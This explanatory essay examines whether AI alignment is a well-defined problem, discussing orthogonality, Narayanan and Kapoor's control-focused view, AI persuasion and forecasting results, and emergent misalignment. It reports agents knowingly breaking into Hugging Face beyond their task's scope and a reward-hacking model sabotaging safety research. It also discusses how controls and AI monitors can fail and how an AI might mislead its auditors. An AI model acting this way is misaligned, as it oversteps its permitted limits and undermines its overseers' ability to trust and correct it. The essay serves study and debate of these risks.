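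Mitchell begins with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old computer that she once programmed. When she typed it after an error, the machine would guess what she had been trying to do, and it was right surprisingly often. She sees alignment as a modern and much larger version of the same problem. For example, one programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backwards. People who fear superintelligence expect similar failures from far more powerful systems.

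Mitchell objects to the idea of a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and has no goals until people insert some. She argues that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of such a machine. In humans, at least, intelligence is closely connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent AI would have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do.

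Mitchell is right about common sense. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain would also be better at working out what a speaker means. If it sincerely took "make paper clips" as a request to wipe out humanity, it would not fit the definition of a superintelligence. The Roomba is not a counterexample, since it received only a score and had no request to misread. Mitchell's objection about goals is harder to assess, because it depends on exactly what Bostrom proposed.

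### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

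This orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it does not imply that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds that exist. Height and weight are correlated in people, but some people are tall and light. So the thesis could be true even if Mitchell's evidence about humans is entirely correct. Bostrom regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The thesis also does not require anyone to insert the goals. In a footnote, Bostrom warns that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. Mitchell's view is similar, but Bostrom sees this difficulty as part of the danger.

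The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a hostile AI is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the risk by treating the possibility as evidence of likelihood. If AI systems absorb their goals from human culture, as in Mitchell's picture, bizarre goals may be much rarer than one would expect from the range of possible minds. But this is only limited reassurance, because plenty of clever people raised in human culture have had terrible aims.

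### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for a fault in the logic instead. They reduce the usual case for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any goals can accompany any level of intelligence.
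3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is the ability humans have, to a greater degree. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find efficient ways of reaching whatever goal one has. The premises then don't support the conclusion, because they are about different things. Müller and Cannon therefore try using a single meaning throughout.

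| Meaning used in both premises | People would lose control | Any goals are possible |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | True | Doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a greater intellect should be able to as well |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because a superb chess program knows nothing beyond the board | True |

Defenders usually answer the doubt about chess programs by imagining one that works out that it would win more often with more electricity, or with no humans alive to interfere. Müller and Cannon reply that such a program already has general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can reason so far beyond chess would stop before considering whether its goal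 is worth having. They imagine a Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but can't consider that killing everyone would be bad, and they find that limit arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could consider any of these thoughts. But it might not accept them, because intelligence also involves rejecting false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program measures good and bad only by games won, then "killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal" is false by that measure.

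Häggström gives a similar answer about reflection on goals. A machine needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and the only standard it has is its present goal. A paper-clip maximiser that expects to make a billion clips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems, will keep its goal. It would switch only if it expected switching to produce more clips, for instance if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it unless it switched and offered to maintain a mountain of clips if it did. All of this reasoning serves a goal, so he concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

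This seems to answer the charge that the argument relies on two meanings, but it limits where the argument applies. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paper clips and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paper-clip maximiser. Its real goal must have been to make clips until something worthier came along. On this view, no system could count as giving up its final goal for a worthier one, because the change would prove that its final goal had been something else. The argument therefore holds for any machine with a fixed final goal, but it gives no reason to think that real AI systems have one. Häggström leaves open whether humans do.

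He also concedes that moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, leaves some questions unsettled. If moral facts exist, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent Go program might reconsider its goal. Bostrom answers that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such facts.

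Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this damage would be the result of superintelligence. Their concession matters more than their conclusion to whether alignment is well-posed, because a machine that is very good at reaching its goals and never questions them needs to have the right goals.

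### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Philosophers have long disputed whether moral knowledge can motivate anyone by itself. David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot make anyone act without some desire. Bostrom summarizes Hume's view as "belief and motive are separate". Immanuel Kant, as Müller and Cannon present him, held that more rational beings both understand better what is moral and are more motivated to act on it.

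Intent alignment doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. "My operator doesn't want this" is a belief about another person's wishes, not about right and wrong, and Kant's view gives no reason to expect such a belief to move anyone by itself. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand his victim's wishes very well, but this doesn't make him want to fulfil them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, makes a related point about the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and assumed that the monster would too. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky writes that they "did not think about the insectoid's mind". The monster could learn exactly whom the artists found attractive without feeling any attraction itself.

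Mitchell may be right that a superintelligence would know what people meant, but it could still do something else. She is also right that the usual statement of the danger is too simple. She quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans with "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". But nobody gives a human assistant a complete list of preferences either. A good assistant fills in the gaps because he is trying to help. In Christiano's terms, developers have to ensure that an AI is trying to help, because it could understand what people want without trying to do it.

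Mitchell did not assume that an AI would even understand what people mean. In 2022 she called grasping humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI. Her example was truthfulness. People want an assistant to be truthful but also to protect privacy and avoid insulting anyone, and they could not list every situation where this matters.

### An agent that knew the limits of its task

Evidence from 2026 shows that current AI systems can sometimes recognise what people want and still act against it. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. One agent noted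 that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but gave two reasons to go ahead, "task impossible, peers doing it", and concluded, "We should continue."

Unlike Christiano's apple-buying assistant, this agent had the right information about what people intended and went ahead anyway. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and saw no case in which an agent decided the attack was part of its task. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, although one refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

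Misunderstanding therefore cannot explain what this agent did. Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine's realisations would stop short of ethics. The incident suggests that these realisations need not, since some agents did ask themselves whether the attack was ethical, but mostly carried on.

METR based its finding about what the agents recognised on only 10 to 30 transcripts, and to analyse them it relied heavily on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully reflect what caused their actions. The most important limitation is that these agents were not superintelligent. A far more capable system might comply more reliably, especially if developers learn to train for compliance, but a single incident cannot settle whether it would.

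It is also unclear whether the agents had goals in Bostrom's sense. An agent whose only final goal was to pass its own test should not have risked failing it to help others, but METR found that several did. "Peers doing it" is the sort of reason people give for joining in something they know is wrong. Such a reason fits Mitchell's idea that an AI's goals would have social origins better than it fits the paper-clip maximiser, though here the social influence made matters worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produce them.

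Mitchell's claim that the problem cannot be defined without a theory of intelligence now looks too strong. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended. This requires evidence of what the agent recognised and did, but no general theory of intelligence. The word "intended" is still a problem, though. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the reasoning of the agent at Hugging Face as an example of misalignment, but warns that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If nobody specifies the intention beforehand, people can call almost any bad result unintended. That agent had stated the limit before it decided to continue, so judging that it went too far did not require hindsight. The judgement would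 be harder if an agent did something its instructions never mentioned and its user could not say afterwards whether she would have allowed it.

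## Narayanan and Kapoor: whether power, not intelligence, is what matters

Kelly and Mitchell both ask what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the safety debate should be about power instead. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

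### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with Kelly's objection that intelligence is poorly defined across species and has no single scale. They put more weight on the point that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. They regard AI as one more tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which the AI would surpass those people.

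This lets them divide the usual story about superintelligence into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable, meaning better at tasks, and this gives them more power. Then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they don't mind whether people call the result superhuman. In their account, people who fear superintelligence take the first step for granted and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

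Their comparison with assisted humans is less informative than it looks, because a team that includes an AI can always match that AI by doing whatever it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than that. Suppose an AI answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and its human partner 70 per cent. If the partner overrules the AI on a random fifth of the questions, the team's score falls to 86 per cent. A person who can't tell when a much stronger AI is wrong can keep up with it only by deferring to it, and deferring is safe only if the AI is trying to help. A chess player who copies every move from a program built to make him lose will lose. So the claim that people using AI will be able to match AI on its own assumes something close to Christiano's intent alignment, at least for the systems those people use.

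The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, replied to the essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a spoof paper that uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Nobody can say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Like the Princeton blog post's reply to Kelly, this is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't answer the argument about power.

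Power has no single scale either. It is hard to say whether a central banker is more powerful than an admiral, so Kelly's difficulty also applies to ranking systems by power in general. But particular powers are easier to check. An engineer can test whether an agent can spend money, send email or reach the internet, whereas nobody has a comparable test for its motives. The test has to cover what the agent can do in practice as well as what its developers meant to allow. OpenAI's agents, for example, managed to get access to the internet before they broke into Hugging Face.

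### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, on relatively few real-world tasks. They argue that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the world is partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit on them. Their examples are forecasting and persuasion.

Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Nearly all of the error comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster scores only slightly better.

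But the figure of 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an obscure local poll would reveal that the candidate's chance is either 90 per cent or 50 per cent, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Someone who read the poll would score 0.17 on average. A forecaster who reads more can therefore reduce error that is irreducible for others, and AI systems can read a great deal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for separate questions. It estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas because few require fast reactions or long calculations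 at high speed, but speed also matters when there is more to read than a person has time for.

The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It suggests that people in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and people in 2010 at the level of individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. Each time, someone later did better. This makes it unlikely that progress has stopped exactly at today's level, but it doesn't show how much more forecasting can improve.

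Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold "particularly" for "teams of humans", and "especially if" those humans are "augmented with simple automated tools".

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

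Neither result meets the conditions. One shows parity rather than outperformance, and the other is a win in a single tournament, which usually takes some luck. The cup covered many kinds of events, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, so it did not test geopolitics alone. It also did not pit AI against an organised team of experts with their own tools. Telling the Future calls such wins "exhibition results", even though its writer works with one of the competing companies. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, experts also think that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

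The prediction has held so far, but it could fail within a year if Metaculus's projection is right. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and if language models count as "simple automated tools", the prediction can't be meaningfully tested, because the human side can always copy the AI's answer.

### Persuasion

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise self-interest because many experiments only ask people whether they believe something, which requires no sacrifice. They also give little weight to a test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly.

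Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

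| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

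The AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Speed therefore also mattered in this task, where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected people to be near the limit of possible performance.

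The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, participants who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

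None of these results meets the condition about self-interest. People give up nothing by changing a rating, and donating up to £1 to a children's charity is a smaller version of the £20 donation that Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

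The experiments nevertheless count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If human persuaders were already near the limit of persuasion, an AI should not have beaten world champions who had chosen the topics and prepared for the contest. The narrower prediction could still be correct, because people might resist harmful requests much more than political arguments. To test it directly, researchers would have to try to talk people into harming themselves, which few could ethically do.

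The condition also leaves out some of the danger, because an AI that wanted to escape oversight would not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. It could persuade an auditor that it was safe, and she might approve it believing she was doing her job well. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that control will be much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". For control, it matters whether an AI can mislead the people in charge of it, even when they lose nothing by believing it.

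### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes. Developers can leave safety decisions to a well-aligned AI, or they can have a person approve everything it does, which is slow and tends to turn the person into a rubber stamp. Between these extremes they list many methods from other fields:

- Auditors check a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
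- Monitoring software alerts people when behaviour departs from what they expect, and circuit breakers stop the system if it passes a set threshold.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its task requires.
- Designers make important actions reversible.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones.

They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control, much as factory workers now supervise machines that do what people once did by hand. Companies would have a commercial reason to do it, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be useful, and regulators could add pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on alignment, but they call it "fuzzy and unrealistic" to seek a guarantee that a future superintelligence will share human values. (In a 2024 essay they had already argued that safety is not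 a property of a model on its own.)

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paper-clip story in the same way. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible would soon be sent back for repair. Organisations give systems more responsibility only after they have done well with less, so a machine that took orders too literally would never gain access to the world's resources. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to detect deception, and build further defences outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could still show the true risk to be zero.

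The AI Futures Project doubts that organisations are so careful. It cites an untested update to the chatbot Grok that led it to publicly call itself "MechaHitler". Grok was briefly withdrawn, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The project also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital having decided to adopt it. These examples show that AI can gain influence without a careful sequence of trials, but not that anyone would give an unproven system control of a power station.

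The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that controls that stop weak adversaries can fail against strong ones. Good passwords and spam filters work against ordinary criminals, but not against a determined national intelligence service. Intelligence services have excellent computer security and still check whether their own employees are spies. The AI Futures Project thinks controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but will fail against systems far beyond that level unless those systems are also on our side.

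An example shows how the two approaches fit together. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks and try something forbidden in one task out of a hundred, and controls stop 99 per cent of those attempts. A hundred attempts will succeed. Developers could cut this to fifty by improving alignment enough to halve the number of attempts, or by improving the controls enough to halve the share that gets through. But the calculation assumes that the controls work equally well whatever the agents are like. A highly capable agent with bad aims would wait for the attempts most likely to succeed, so a rate of 99 per cent measured on clumsy attempts could greatly overstate how well the controls would work against it. How far AI's capabilities will exceed what controls can contain is an empirical dispute, which both sides can state without using the word "superintelligence".

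### Common ground and revisions

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 side published a joint text in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved for current systems and that AI will stay misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests do not detect. Both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. But the AI 2027 side considers alignment extremely important for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well, because it expects other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping.

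They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. But they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think nobody could produce it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. On this view, how capable a model is depends on where it works. That makes "superhuman" harder to define for a model alone, but one can still ask a definite question about a given system in a given setting.

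Given this joint text, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably not claiming that alignment is meaningless. They call the problem unsolved and want research on it, which requires some idea of what progress would look like. In a 2026 interview reported by Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects the effects of AI to take decades.

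In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separated two arguments that some readers had confused. They explained in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change employment slowly because organisations are slow to adopt it, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were writing about human attackers, and proposed making society more resilient to them. An AI agent that gains access without permission doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt it either, which weakens their earlier argument that a system must prove itself in small tasks before it can do serious damage.

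They turned to such agents later in the year, after the attack on Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) argues that known control methods would have prevented that attack, and that alignment alone is not enough to prevent others. It also says that the problem of controlling AI agents is still unsolved, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in control, including in research on better methods. Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, but their optimism is more conditional than in 2025, when they said that staying in control required no technical breakthroughs. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

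A system's aims still matter even with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power. An AI that gains the ability to modify its environment through bank accounts, software and employees can use it for good or bad purposes. Limits on access are most useful when the harmful action requires access that the job does not, and less useful when the same permission allows both. An agent that can sign contracts for a company can sign a ruinous one, and removing that permission would also remove the reason for using the agent.

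Cases of this kind may become common. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions even from a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, a system that made most of a company's decisions would have a great deal of power, even if a person remained formally in charge. They would reply that people should audit it, monitor it and keep the ability to reverse what it does. The auditors would then need to know what goals the system was supposed to pursue. This is still an alignment problem, though it is narrower than aligning a superintelligence with human values because one can list the system's powers and name the people it works for.

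## The phishing email: whether safety can be a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the AI system goes back to their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They use "model" to mean the trained network alone, without the tools, filters and people around it. They claim that someone has to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". If they are right, a developer who tries to make a model safe without saying where and for whom has no definite task.

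The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline on a project the recipient is working on. Nothing in the text is malicious. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. The only way to guarantee that a model refuses every phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

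Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about general biology, so a model could avoid helping him only by refusing to help with any bioengineering. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A truthful model could summarise a news story accurately, and the propagandist could then add the misleading context.

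### What the model cannot see

More formally, let x be the request and z be everything relevant that is missing from the model's input, such as the page behind the link. Harm depends on both x and z, but the model's response can depend only on x. If the same x is harmless with one z and harmful with another, any rule for responding will treat the two cases alike and get one of them wrong.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 identical requests for an email, 990 from marketers and 10 from fraudsters. It can answer them all and help 10 fraudsters, or refuse them all and turn away 990 marketers. Refusing half of them at random would produce 500 errors on average. A more capable model would do no better, because the requests are identical.

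One of these rules may still be better than the other. Suppose helping one fraudster does as much damage as turning away c marketers. Answering everyone then does as much damage as turning away 10c marketers, while refusing everyone turns away 990, so the model should refuse if c is greater than 99. But neither c nor the share of fraudsters can be read from the request, and both depend on where the model is working. In a marketing firm's office, where perhaps one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the model should refuse only if c is greater than 9,999. The problem therefore has a definite solution in each setting, but the solution isn't the same in all of them.

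This also explains a correction that Narayanan and Kapoor made to their essay. They had first listed intimate imagery made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that it fits the rule, because the model can't know whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all such imagery anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile tradeoff. In the terms above, c is high because the harm is severe and a refusal inconveniences an innocent user only slightly. The exceptions they kept are child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. In both cases, the request and the output alone are enough to decide whether to refuse.

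In practice, a fraudster's request is seldom identical to a marketer's, and the wording sometimes gives him away. But he can keep rewriting the request until it looks like one a marketer would send.

### Finding the context elsewhere

Other parts of the system often have access to information that the model lacks. An email scanner, for example, can inspect the link. Narayanan and Kapoor consider scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses the best defence against phishing, whoever wrote the email.

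The company that hosts a model can also look at everything an account has asked for, which they think is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each request from a certain account is 10 per cent more likely to come from a fraudster than from a marketer. One request barely changes the odds of fraud, from 1 in 99 against to 1 in 90. A hundred such requests multiply the odds by nearly 14,000, which makes fraud about 139 times as likely as marketing. (This treats the requests as independent, which real ones never quite are.)

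A third possibility is to find out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identities or the institutions they belong to, because adversaries can easily invent context in a request but find it harder to fake context that has been verified. Imagine that 900 of the 990 marketers pass such a check, that one fraudster slips through, and that the service refuses everyone else. It now turns away 90 marketers and helps one fraudster, so the total harm is 90 + c. That is better than answering everyone if c is above 10, and better than refusing everyone if c is below 900. The check achieves this without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network.

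### Where the argument applies

The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are mainly writing about misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. They think the argument also applies to many cases of bias, accidents and reward hacking (where a system finds an unintended way to score well), "though less strongly", but they don't analyze these fully. They also say that aligning models and testing them for weaknesses has some use.

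The hidden-context argument is restricted to misuse. In the phishing case, the missing information is in the fraudster's head and on his web page, so no work on the model can recover it. If an AI system has bad aims of its own, the information that would reveal them is inside the system, although researchers may be unable to read it. The argument therefore has very little bearing on takeover avoidance or Christiano's intent alignment.

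Accidents are an intermediate case. A system can do harm because of where it is used, even if it has no bad aims and no bad user. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Operating domains

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has long argued that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their components. On her view, nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant it is in. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which approaches AI from the same tradition, compares a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can use. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way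 to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

In many industries, developers have to defend such choices in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. For a self-driving car, engineers call this environment the operational design domain. It specifies conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather.

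The domain of a general-purpose language model is hard to define. Users can ask it about any subject in dozens of languages, and other companies connect it to new tools after its release. If the domain is "anything anyone might ask", it includes both the marketer's email and the fraudster's, and no rule handles both correctly. If the domain is one airline's customer service desk, engineers can write a safety case, but it will cover the airline's product rather than the model itself.

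Some standards allow engineers to analyse a component before they know how anyone will use it. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for simple machinery. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the back axle and each front wheel, or only at the rear. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing an actual design. The problem is harder for a language model because nobody could list all the ways it might be used.

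But the same tradition also gives reasons to care about the model itself. Engineers who design a safe system require its critical components to meet high standards. They also look for common mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same ones. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so an AI that monitors another AI may miss the faults it should catch. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of controls, which includes AI systems that monitor other AI systems, because how well such monitoring works depends partly on the models themselves.

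McDermid and colleagues want to combine the two approaches. Tests on a model would identify general ways it fails, such as when conditions differ from those in its training. Engineers would then ask what each kind of failure would do in a particular setting, for instance whether the differences between French and German roads could send a self-driving car off course. McDermid and colleagues describe this as a matter for research, and they doubt that established methods can yet handle general-purpose AI.

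### Conduct that carries over between contexts

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the 2024 essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). The reply argues that it sometimes makes sense to change the model and sometimes the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either across the board is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that aligning models is useless, so they and O'Keefe disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe is also answering a slightly different question, because a change to one part can be worth making even if only the whole can count as safe. Better tyres, for example, make a car safer, although no tyre is safe at every speed.

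A more direct challenge comes from experiments in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behavior on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code without telling the user could also misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model trained on insecure code did worse on all six benchmarks. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. The paper suggests that deception rose most because writing flawed code without saying so is a kind of deception.

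The effect is not limited to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models, one narrowly trained in medicine, one in finance and one in sports. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its field eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

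Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model the company trained, which learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When Anthropic had it work on a real codebase used for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

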